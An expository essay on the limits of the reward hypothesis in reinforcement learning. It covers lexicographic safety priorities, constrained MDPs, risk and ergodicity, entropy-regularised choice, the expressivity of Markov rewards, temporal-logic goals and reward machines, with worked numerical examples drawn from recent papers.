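An agent can have several aims without violating the axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that if the weights depend on the situation, the situation can become part of the state. The paper also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal different kinds of prediction error, but this evidence is about how brains learn and doesn't rule out ranking an animal's outcomes by a single number. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022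 that rewards with several components can express more goals in MDPs than single-number rewards can. Bowling and colleagues note that these additional goals violate at least one axiom.

### Ignoring small differences

Suppose the taxi's designer puts avoiding collisions first, but ignores differences in risk of less than one collision per million trips. The taxi should then take the safer of two routes if their risks differ by at least that much, and the faster one otherwise.

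| Route | Collisions per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0.8 | 25 |
| C | 1.6 | 20 |

Suppose someone prefers route B to route A and route C to route B because each is faster, but prefers A to C because A is safer. These preferences violate transitivity. The standard defence of the axiom is that such a person would pay a little to switch from A to B, again from B to C, and again from C back to A, ending up with the original route and less money. Bowling and colleagues simply hold that no coherent goal can involve a cycle.

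The designer could instead measure the tolerance from the safest available route. A and B are then acceptable, and the taxi takes B. But if roadworks close A, B becomes the safest route, C falls within the tolerance, and the taxi switches to C. Closing a route the taxi wasn't using has changed its choice between B and C. Transitivity is hard to give up, and this rule looks more like a rough substitute for an exchange rate than a goal in its own right.

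### Strict priority

A designer might want the office robot never to trade safety for cans. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises this preference as an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, any lottery with a positive chance of a designated unsafe outcome, such as injuring someone, is worse than every lottery with no chance of it.

This breaks continuity. Suppose three cans are better than two, and two are better than an injury. Continuity requires some mixture of three cans and an injury to be exactly as good as two cans. But every mixture with a chance of injury is worse than two cans, and a mixture with no chance of injury is just three cans, which is better.

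The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility, but it is a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first numbers, then by their second numbers if the first are tied, and so on. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough for Safety First, provided continuity holds among the safe outcomes. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0).

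| Plan | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cans for certain | 0 | 3 |
| 2 cans for certain | 0 | 2 |
| 99% chance of 10 cans, 1% chance of an injury | −0.01 | 9.9 |

The plans appear in order of preference. Replacing the 10 cans with 10 million would not move the last plan up.

If the preferences are also memoryless, these utilities break down into rewards for single events, as ordinary utilities do, except that each reward is a pair of numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite MDPs with such rewards still have a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every state, so this guarantee doesn't depend on continuity. Their proof assumes that the agent discounts every component of the reward. The chance of ever injuring someone is undiscounted, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the example that motivates it.

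They acknowledge that an ordinary reward may be enough in a single known environment. Suppose that any two of the robot's plans with different injury risks differ by at least one percentage point, and that no two plans differ by more than 10 cans. A penalty above 1,000 cans per injury then always puts safety first. In a building where risks can differ by a hundredth of a point, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 cans. No finite penalty works in every environment, for much the same reason that no fixed γ works in every MDP. Blackwell optimality also applies a strict priority, ranking policies by gain first and bias second.

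Defenders of continuity can argue that almost nobody's priorities are this strict. Every taxi trip carries some risk of a collision, so a taxi that put safety strictly first would never drive. A designer who lets it drive has accepted some trade-off between safety and transport. Strict priority also means that the second aim rarely affects a decision, because it matters only when options are equally safe, and estimated risks are almost never exactly equal. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that aims that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice, but suggest that keeping an AI system inside a sandbox could be one.

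The paper also compares strict priority with two alternatives, for an agent that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. Under strict priority, the agent goes all the way round the region. If a penalty for risk is added to the path length, the agent goes through part of the region, because the shorter path is worth some risk. Setting a limit on risk can produce either path, depending on the limit.

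### Limits on expected cost

The last of these approaches is studied using constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others above set limits. For example, a government may want to maintain economic output while limiting the spread of a virus. Such goals can violate independence. In a small example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent chooses L or R twice, which produces one of four histories.

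| History | Total of r₁ | Total of r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected total of r₁ while keeping the expected total of r₂ at zero or above. Lottery A gives RL or RR with equal probability, and lottery B gives LL for certain.

| Lottery | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
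| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of A or RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But after mixing each with RR, both lotteries are within the limit and the one containing B has more r₁, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

The same goal breaks continuity. Let D be an even chance of LR or RR, which is within the limit but has an expected r₁ of 0. D is then worse than A and better than LL. Any mixture of A and LL breaks the limit unless it is all A, so none is exactly as good as D. (Bowling and colleagues print this example with RR in place of LL, but by their own table RR is within the limit, and the example then fails.)

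The case for independence is strongest when we follow the agent through time. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent either RR or a choice between A and B. Before the toss, it plans to choose B. If the toss then gives it the choice, B breaks the limit and the agent wants A. An agent with a limit on expected cost therefore has to bind itself in advance or abandon its plan. Bowling and colleagues propose a further axiom to rule this out, sequential consistency, which requires that what an agent prefers after a given history not depend on other histories that could have happened but didn't.

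A limit on an average is easier to defend for a fleet. If half of a large fleet of robots produces LL and the other half RR, the fleet's actual total r₂ is zero, because the good half compensates for the bad half. The relevant outcome is then the fleet's history, and a large penalty for fleet totals below zero is consistent with independence. A designer who wants each run to stay within the limit can also penalise every history that breaks it. A limit violates independence only when it applies to an expectation over what might happen to one agent.

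### Why one reward does not reproduce a limit

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost does not capture the limit, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows with an example. An agent on the left can stay there, which gives r₀ = r₁ = 0, or move right, which gives r₀ = 1 and r₁ = −1. An agent on the right stays there and gets r₀ = r₁ = 1. Only the first step counts (γ = 0), and the expected r₁ must be at least zero.

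If the agent starts on the left with probability β and stays there with probability p, its expected r₁ is 1 − β − β(1 − p). This is at least zero only if p is at least (2β − 1)/β. Since moving right also earns r₀, the agent should stay no more often than this constraint requires.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best probability of staying | Expected r₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
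| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, the only deterministic policy within the limit is to stay on the left, which yields 0.2. Randomising with suitable probabilities doubles that score. The best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start. An ordinary MDP has neither property, because some deterministic policy is best from every state.

The two rewards can be combined into one, r₀ + λr₁, where λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit. From the left, moving right is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves, and if λ is above 1, it always stays. If λ is exactly 1, every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit, so the reward does not favour the correct policy over the others. No fixed reward can make the correct policy the only optimal one when only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, because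 some deterministic policy will do at least as well on that reward.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so always playing rock is one of her best replies. But Bob could then change his strategy and exploit her, unless she also plays each move a third of the time. In the constrained problem, the Lagrange multiplier corresponds to Bob's strategy, so a solution has to do well even when the multiplier can change.

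*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a method. It covers constrained MDPs and other problems whose objective is a convex function of the policy's stationary distribution. The paper shows that a stationary reward cannot, in general, express such objectives, but that the problems can be solved as a game in which one player sets the costs and the other chooses the policy. In Szepesvári's example, the first player would raise λ when the agent broke the limit and lower it when the agent was within the limit. The agent maximises an ordinary reward in each round, but that reward changes between rounds.

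Designers may not want a randomised policy. Szepesvári mentions a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which makes its decisions hard to explain or reproduce. But a suitable deterministic policy is much harder to find. If randomisation is allowed and there is a common discount factor, a policy within the limits can be found by linear programming. For deterministic policies, even checking whether one exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Szepesvári proves this by setting limits that a deterministic policy can meet only by visiting every state exactly once before returning to its start, and finding such a route is a classic hard problem.

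### Penalising variance

Many designers want reliable results as well as good ones, so they might score a policy by its mean total minus the variance of that total. A sure total of 3 scores 3, and a sure total of 0 scores 0. An even chance of 3 or 0 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75, which is lower than the score for a sure 0.

This preference violates independence. Since a sure 3 is better than a sure 0, independence requires that an even chance of 3 or 0 be better than an even chance of 0 or 0. The preference is also hard to defend as a goal, because the rejected gamble can't turn out worse than the preferred option.

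Bowling and colleagues instead blame the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In their example, the agent first gets a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses between rewards of 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total reward with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1, which scores higher if the objective is the mean minus more than twice the variance. The agent has to remember the first reward to do this, so no Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy. They suggest adding the missing information to the state.

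The fifth axiom does fail. With a penalty of 1 per unit of variance and a transition worth 1, γ(t) must be about 0.24 for comparisons between sure totals, but 1 for comparisons between lotteries with equal means and different variances. But independence fails even with only one step and nothing to remember. Adding memory can produce a reward that leads to the right behaviour in their example, but it can't make the designer's preferences between lotteries fit an expected utility.

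Abel and colleagues attribute the problem to independence, and cite a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the result of an 89% chance, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option is picked. By independence, this shared part shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

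An agent can dislike risk without violating independence. Its designer can use a utility that rises ever more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. A sure 3 then has utility 1.73, a sure 1.5 has utility 1.22, and an even chance of 3 or 0 has expected utility 0.87. The agent prefers the sure 1.5 to the gamble, which has the same mean, but prefers the gamble to a sure 0. The first four axioms hold because the agent maximises the expected value of a function of the history. The fifth fails because the first can adds 1 to the utility and the second adds only 0.41, so the reward has to depend on the running total.

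One curved utility satisfies the fifth axiom as well. Let u = 1 − e^(−c), where c is the undiscounted total and no single reward is negative. If a transition adds x to the total and the rest of the history has utility u, the whole history has utility

(1 − e^(−x)) + e^(−x)u

This has the form given in the Markov Reward Theorem, with a reward of 1 − e^(−x) and a discount of e^(−x). A can gives a reward of 0.63 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.37, while a blank step gives 0 and leaves later rewards unchanged. So a Markov reward can express some aversion to risk if the discount can depend on the transition.

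### The multiplicative bet

Another objection is that expected value can be the wrong thing to maximise even when the rewards are right. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on a simple game. A player starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of their wealth to invest in each round. On a fair coin flip, they either gain 50% of the investment or lose 40% of it. If they invest everything, each round multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The expected factor is 1.05, so investing everything maximises expected wealth. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round.

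| Rounds | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 | 25% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.01% |

Almost all of the expected value comes from a few enormous fortunes, while almost every player is ruined. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm, did somewhat better than investing everything but still lost money.

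A reward process is ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the long-run average of a single run. In this game the two differ. Maximising average reward doesn't help, because average reward is also defined using an expected value, and investing everything is still optimal. The problem is less common in a finite MDP. Baumann and colleagues show that the two averages agree in the long run if the policy isn't periodic and the agent ends up in the same set of states wherever it starts. This result doesn't apply to the game because wealth has no upper bound and never settles into a stable distribution.

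Their other example is weaker. A delivery robot earns about 89 points per trip on a direct route, where it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each time, and 80 on a safe one. The direct route looks better for a single trip, but its expected total over all trips can never exceed 8,910, and after 23 trips the safe route is ahead. A long-lived robot that maximises either its undiscounted expected total or its average reward would already choose the safe route, so the example shows only that it is a mistake to look just one trip ahead.

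Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies for the investment game, and in tests each led to better results than standard training. The first learns a transformation of wealth from data and rewards the agent for changes in the transformed value. It needs a record of how returns develop over a run, and the transformation can't yet vary with the agent's state or action. The second adds the long-run growth rate to the objective, estimating it from a geometric mean over a window of recent steps. It works only with a finite set of actions and adds two settings to tune. The third makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode and learn from the whole sequence. The agent then has to learn how its situation develops over time, which is difficult in complex environments. So far, researchers have tested all three only on fairly simple tasks.

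A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the first remedy also maximises an expected sum. Its rewards add up to the change in transformed wealth, just as history-dependent rewards add up to the change in utility. If the transformation is the logarithm, the reward for investing everything is ln 1.5 = 0.41 after a win and ln 0.6 = −0.51 after a loss, an average of −0.05. These rewards depend only on the latest toss and the fraction invested, so they satisfy all five axioms with a discount of 1. An agent maximises their expected total by investing a quarter of its wealth each round, which makes median wealth grow by about 0.6% per round.

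This reply seems right insofar as the game is a problem with one choice of reward rather than with expected sums, but it doesn't specify which reward a designer should choose. Someone who values each unit of money equally, however rich they are, breaks no axiom by investing everything. Most people's discomfort with that policy suggests they don't value money this way.

### Agents that value having a choice

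Some popular algorithms break independence on purpose. In soft actor-critic, for example, the bonus for random actions is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Let Q(a) be the value of action a. The best policy with this bonus is the softmax policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The value of the situation is then

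(1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ(a))

If β is 1 and there are two actions worth 1 each, this comes to 1.69, whereas an even lottery between them is worth 1. Independence requires the two values to be equal, because the probabilities and outcomes are the same.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only when the randomness comes from the environment and the agent follows a fixed deterministic plan. When the agent is choosing, the extra 0.69 is the value of having the choice, since an agent with options can still change its mind. Pitis leaves it to the agent's designer to decide whether the agent should value this.

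Different axioms then govern the agent's choices. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an action must never lower the value of the set of available actions. The ratio between two actions' probabilities may depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. The probability of an action may depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Pitis proves that, with at least three actions and discounts below 1, these conditions lead only to the softmax policy and the entropy bonus. He acknowledges that the last condition is strong and that the result depends heavily on it. The axioms do not fix β, and he shows that the agent's expected reward, excluding the bonus, never falls as β rises.

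The conditions give poor results when some options are near-copies of others. Pitis considers a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one different response 9%. The paraphrases also inflate the value of having a choice. With β = 1, that value is ln 11 (about 2.4), whereas two distinct responses would give ln 2 (about 0.69). One remedy is to group similar responses, choose a group and then choose within it, but this requires the designer to decide which responses count as similar.

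## Preferences about order and timing that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Preferences can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still have no Markov reward that expresses them. This happens when the value of a transition depends on what came before it. For example, opening a door may be valuable only if the robot has already fetched the key. A reward that depends on the whole history can express such a preference, but it may need a separate value for every history, so researchers look for forms of reward between Markov and fully history-dependent ones.

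### Three ways to state a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues ask which tasks a designer can convey to an agent using only a Markov reward. They fix the environment, the starting state and the discount factor γ, and consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

Naming one best policy often leaves too much out. On a grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't tell Bob that standing still is better than walking into the fire. So Alice can state her task in any of these ways:

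| Alice supplies | What the reward has to do |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Give them all the same value from the start, and every other policy a lower value |
| An order on policies, possibly with some pairs unranked | Rank their values from the start in that order |
| An order on trajectories (runs of N states and actions) | Rank their discounted totals in that order |

An order on trajectories can express a preference such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, get halfway within twenty". Abel and colleagues also consider a looser criterion, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

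They prove that, for each kind of task, some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. Letting Alice choose γ as well doesn't always help. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) overstates the result, as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. But in an environment with a single state, Alice can always reward the acceptable actions and no others.

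### Two counterexamples

In one example, Bob starts in the left of two states, where action 2 keeps him there and action 1 takes him to the right. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. Bob never reaches the right state under this policy, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same history and rewards, and no choice of rewards can make the acceptable policy better than the other.

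In the other, more troubling example, the robot alternates between room A and room B and searches either the floor or the tables in each. Alice accepts the two policies that search the floor in one room and the tables in the other, but not the two that search the floor in both rooms or the tables in both.

For any rewards, the values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each sum includes every room-action pair once, with the same weight. If the acceptable policies share the highest value, the unacceptable ones must have that value too. The looser criterion can't be met either, because two numbers can't both be larger than each of two others with the same sum.

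It does help if Alice also accepts searching the floor in both rooms. With a reward of 1 for the floor, 0 for the tables and γ = 0.5, the three acceptable policies are worth 2, 1.33 and 0.67 from room A, and searching the tables in both rooms is worth 0. But any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good also makes searching the tables in both rooms just as good.

Bowling and colleagues trace the two examples to different causes. In the example with the unreachable state, Alice prefers one of two policies that produce the same histories. They define a goal as a ranking of histories, so a goal can't distinguish these policies. This redefines "goal" but excludes little that matters. Alice has a reason to care what Bob would do on the right only if he might end up there, for instance because action 2 sometimes fails. The two policies then produce different histories with some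 probability, and a reward can distinguish them.

The two-room example violates temporal γ-indifference. Alice wants the robot to search the tables in room B if it searched the floor in room A, but the floor in B if it searched the tables in A. Under the axiom, an earlier transition can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but can't reverse it.

This diagnosis doesn't answer the objection. Alice's instruction is sensible, since she may want to try out both methods, and a utility function over whole histories can express it. The theorem identifies the axiom that the instruction breaks, but breaking it isn't a separate reason to think the instruction isn't a goal. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others in which adding information to the state solves the problem.

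### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows.

1. List the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. These form the fringe.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, calculate the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the unknown rewards.
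3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If ε is positive, the rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the two-room example, both unacceptable policies are on the fringe. Their total value would have to be at least 2ε below the acceptable policies' total, but the totals are equal, so ε can't be positive.

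The algorithm takes polynomial time if rewards can be any real numbers. If Alice may use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard. A version of the algorithm searches for one reward that works in several environments with the same states and actions. Such a reward may not exist even if the task can be expressed in each environment with a different reward, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be in.

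To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. By default, the environment had four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly all settings. The looser criterion made more sets expressible, and sets with more varied policies were expressible less often. But people don't choose tasks at random, so we can't infer from these results how often designers will run into the problem.

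They also tested a designed reward on a four-by-three grid where 35% of moves slip sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent chose a safe sideways move and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, Q-learning with the designed reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, so the usual reward doesn't quite express this task. The faster learning is less surprising, since Alice had to know the right policies to design the reward.

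### Combining aims with different time preferences

Timing can cause problems even when each of an agent's aims has a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The person weights the two aims equally now and adds their discounted values.

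| Step | Play is worth | Work is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Play |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Work |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2. Working from the start is worth 3, and playing forever is worth 1. But if the person weights the two aims equally again on the second step, playing once more looks best. They then put off work every day and end up with the worst of the three outcomes. The reversal resembles the one under hyperbolic discounting, although both aims here have geometric weights.

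Pitis proves that no choice of numbers avoids this problem unless the discounts are equal. He assumes that each aim and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are time-consistent. He also assumes that if two prospects are equally good under every aim, they are equally good under the combination. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every situation.

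Suppose two plans that start tomorrow are equally good for play but differ by d for work, and let w be the weight on work. Seen from today, the difference for work is 0.9d, so the combined values differ by 0.9wd. Tomorrow the combined values will differ by wd, so the combined discount must be 0.9. The same argument with work and play swapped shows that the combined discount must be 0.5, which is a contradiction.

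The solution is to multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount after each step. If both weights start at 1, they become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one step, and 0.25 and 0.81 after two. On the second step, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. The right trade-off depends on how much time has passed, and a reward based only on the latest transition can't reflect that. But the agent needs to store only one extra number for each aim, not its whole history.

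The drawback is that the agent follows its initial preferences forever. After ten steps, it gives work about 357 times the weight of play, even if the person has since changed their mind. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights also drift towards the person's current preferences. A setting η controls how much of the old weights the agent keeps.

He tests this on someone who gradually comes to want a break every ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2 by the person's original preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then takes a break every ten steps, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps, and the value falls to 2.635. So the agent can adapt to new preferences while losing little value under the old ones, although it is no longer fully time-consistent.

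The same conflict can arise between people, such as a couple who share a household robot but differ in patience. Pitis notes that the conflict would disappear if one discount were correct for everyone, but he leaves open whether such a discount exists.

### Goals in temporal logic

Some goals concern an entire endless run, such as "visit A again and again and never enter B". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such goals that adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In LTL, this goal is "always eventually A, and always not B". A run either satisfies the goal or doesn't, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of satisfying it.

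LTL goals are a subset of the ω-regular goals, which a finite automaton can check. The automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. It accepts or rejects an endless run based on which states keep recurring.

An obvious way to turn the goal into rewards is to give a reward of 1 for each visit to A and nothing once the agent has entered B. Suppose a robot at A can return there by a one-step shortcut, with a 1% chance of entering B instead, or by a ten-step detour that is always safe. If the robot always takes the shortcut, it will eventually enter B, so it satisfies the goal with probability 0. If it always takes the detour, it satisfies the goal with probability 1. Yet the shortcut policy can have the higher discounted value.

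| γ | Always the shortcut | Always the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.08 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 9.55 |
| 0.999 | 90.1 | 99.6 |

With γ = 0.999 the ranking is right, but if the shortcut's risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, the shortcut is worth 909 and the ranking is wrong again. A penalty for entering B has the same weakness as the office robot's penalty for injuries. A designer who doesn't know the risk therefore can't choose a safe γ or a safe penalty in advance.

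Rajeev Alur and colleagues showed in 2022 that this problem is general, a result cited in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024). A translation from LTL to discounted rewards that doesn't use the transition probabilities cannot guarantee that the policies with the highest reward are also the most likely to satisfy the goal.

### Translating the goals into average reward

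Average reward ranks the shortcut and the detour correctly, at 0 and 0.1, but rewarding each visit can still favor the wrong choice. Suppose the robot can go through a gate that leads to B half the time and otherwise lets it visit A on every step forever. The gate's average reward is 0.5, higher than the detour's, although going through it satisfies the goal only half the time.

Average reward is also unaffected by anything that happens only once. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that makes one visit and then stays at home has the same average reward as one that never leaves home, whatever reward each transition carries. So no Markov reward can express this preference, even if the designer knows the environment completely.

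Their solution is a reward machine, which adds a small memory to the reward. It has a finite number of internal states, a rule for moving between them after each transition, and a rule that sets the reward from the internal state and the latest transition. The petrol-station goal needs three internal states.

| Visits so far | Reward per step | Visits after another one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | One |
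| One | 1 | More than one |
| More than one | 0 | More than one |

A car that visits exactly once now has an average reward of 1, and any other has an average of 0.

Le and colleagues prove that every ω-regular goal has a translation of this kind. The machine tracks the automaton's state alongside the environment's. It identifies regions where the agent can satisfy the goal by always taking the same chosen action in a given state. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it follows those actions and nothing after it departs from them. The reward requires particular actions because the same region may contain loops that never visit A.

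Each run then has an average of 1 or 0, so a policy's average reward is the probability that it settles permanently into such a region. The detour now has an average of 1, and the gate has 0.5. A policy within ε of the highest average reward is also within ε of the highest probability of satisfying the goal.

To find these regions, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. With this knowledge, the designer can build a machine about as large as the automaton. Otherwise, the machine can record each transition that occurs and update the regions, but its number of internal states then grows exponentially.

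Reward machines also make learning harder. A count of visits never goes down, so the agent can't return to earlier states of the combined process, and many average-reward algorithms lose their guarantees. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems, using γ = 1 − 1/k and an error of 1/k in round k. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy from some round onwards has the highest average reward. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that round, and no algorithm can guarantee a good policy within a known time for all such problems.

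*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) makes the learning problem easier by covering fewer goals. It requires a communicating MDP and a goal that remains satisfied if we add any finite series of events at the beginning. "Visit A again and again" qualifies, but "never enter B" does not, because one early visit to B violates it. A designer could use "visit A again and again, and eventually stop entering B", which allows a finite number of visits to B.

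Under these assumptions, the best policy satisfies the goal with probability either 1 or 0, so favouring more frequent success does no harm. The reward is 1 each time the automaton makes a move that counts towards acceptance. To let the agent return to earlier states, Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton but not the environment. Each reset has a penalty, which must be large enough that a policy that keeps resetting forever loses more reward than it earns. For example, if a policy resets once every 50 steps, a penalty above 49 is enough, because the policy can earn at most 1 on each of the other 49 steps. The designer may not know how rare such resets can be, so the penalty is another setting to choose.

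Kazemi and colleagues tested the method with Differential Q-learning on a set of communicating MDPs. They report that it reliably found optimal policies in a single continuing run, where earlier methods based on discounting failed. When they allowed environment resets, its training time was competitive with those methods even without using them. These tests support the method for the goals it covers, which exclude strict safety requirements.

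An agent may be required to visit a state A again and again and, subject to that, to get the highest average reward. Suppose A gives no reward and another state, B, gives a reward of 1 per step. If the agent spends k steps in B between visits to A, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.9 for k = 18. Making k larger on every trip raises the long-run average to 1, but the agent then has to count ever higher. No policy with finite memory can keep visiting A forever and also average 1, though one can come as close to 1 as the designer likes.

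### Adding one bit of memory

Reward machines apply a common fix, which is to add whatever matters about the past to the state. Suppose a robot starts in a hall, with a key room to the left and a door to the right, and has to fetch the key before opening the door. It must go left the first time and right when it returns, but a deterministic policy based only on location always chooses the same direction in the hall.

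Simple rewards based on location also fail. A reward for reaching the door sends the robot straight there without the key. Adding a reward for entering the key room lets the robot collect that reward repeatedly by walking in and out.

The state now includes one more bit, which is 0 until the robot enters the key room and 1 from then on. The task ends when the robot reaches the door with the key. The table below lists all the transitions and rewards.

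| Location | Bit | Action | Next location | Next bit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | Left | Key room | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 0 | Right | Door | 0 | 0 |
| Door | 0 | Left | Hall | 0 | 0 |
| Key room | 1 | Right | Hall | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | Left | Key room | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | Right | End | 1 | 1 |

The reward now depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary methods work. With γ = 0.9, the hall is worth 0.81 without the key and 1 with it. The robot goes left when the bit is 0 and right when it is 1, and finishes in three steps. Without access to the bit, the best it can do is toss a coin in the hall, which is worth 0.57.

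Adding one bit can double the number of states, here from three locations to six combinations of location and bit. Two of the six never occur during the task, because entering the key room sets the bit to 1 and reaching the door with the key ends the task. Ten errands in a fixed order multiply the number of states by up to ten. If the errands can be done in any order, the agent needs one bit for each, so 20 errands multiply the number of states by about a million.

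Learning becomes slower because the robot has to find the right action in the hall separately for each value of the bit. It also gets no reward until it has completed the whole sequence. A robot that moves at random takes seven steps on average to earn its first reward, and this wait grows for longer sequences. A designer can speed up learning by building into the algorithm the fact that each action changes the robot's position in the same way for either value of the bit, so that what it learns about the building for one value can be reused for the other.

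The designer should therefore add as little memory as possible. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out the smallest memory sufficient for a given set of preferences over a finite number of steps. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step they share. If the person cares only whether the robot completes the task, every history that ends in the hall with the key can share one memory state.

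Haskell proves that, under certain continuity and time-consistency conditions, no smaller memory supports step-by-step evaluation of the same preferences. However, the method starts from the person's preferences over all histories, which a designer may not be able to state in full.

### Expressivity is only one test

A reward with memory can express more goals than a Markov reward, but it isn't always a better way to state a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* compares rewards to sentences and the preferences they represent to meanings. The choice of language then depends on what it can express, how easily an agent can plan with it, how quickly the agent can learn from it, and how well goals combine.

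Two statements of nearly the same goal can differ in how easy they are to plan from. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for similar behaviour, but the second is easier because a person can start by choosing one dish instead of listing restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards are comparatively easy to plan with, which is a reason to use them when they can express the goal. Average reward can express goals that discounted reward can't, but it is usually harder to compute.

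Extra rewards can also make a goal easier to learn without changing the best policy, but some change it. The paper describes a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards themselves for each improvement on the previous day. Unless they also penalise getting slower, the best strategy is to keep slowing down and improving again, much as the robot could keep walking in and out of the key room. A 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues gives the form that extra rewards must have to avoid this.

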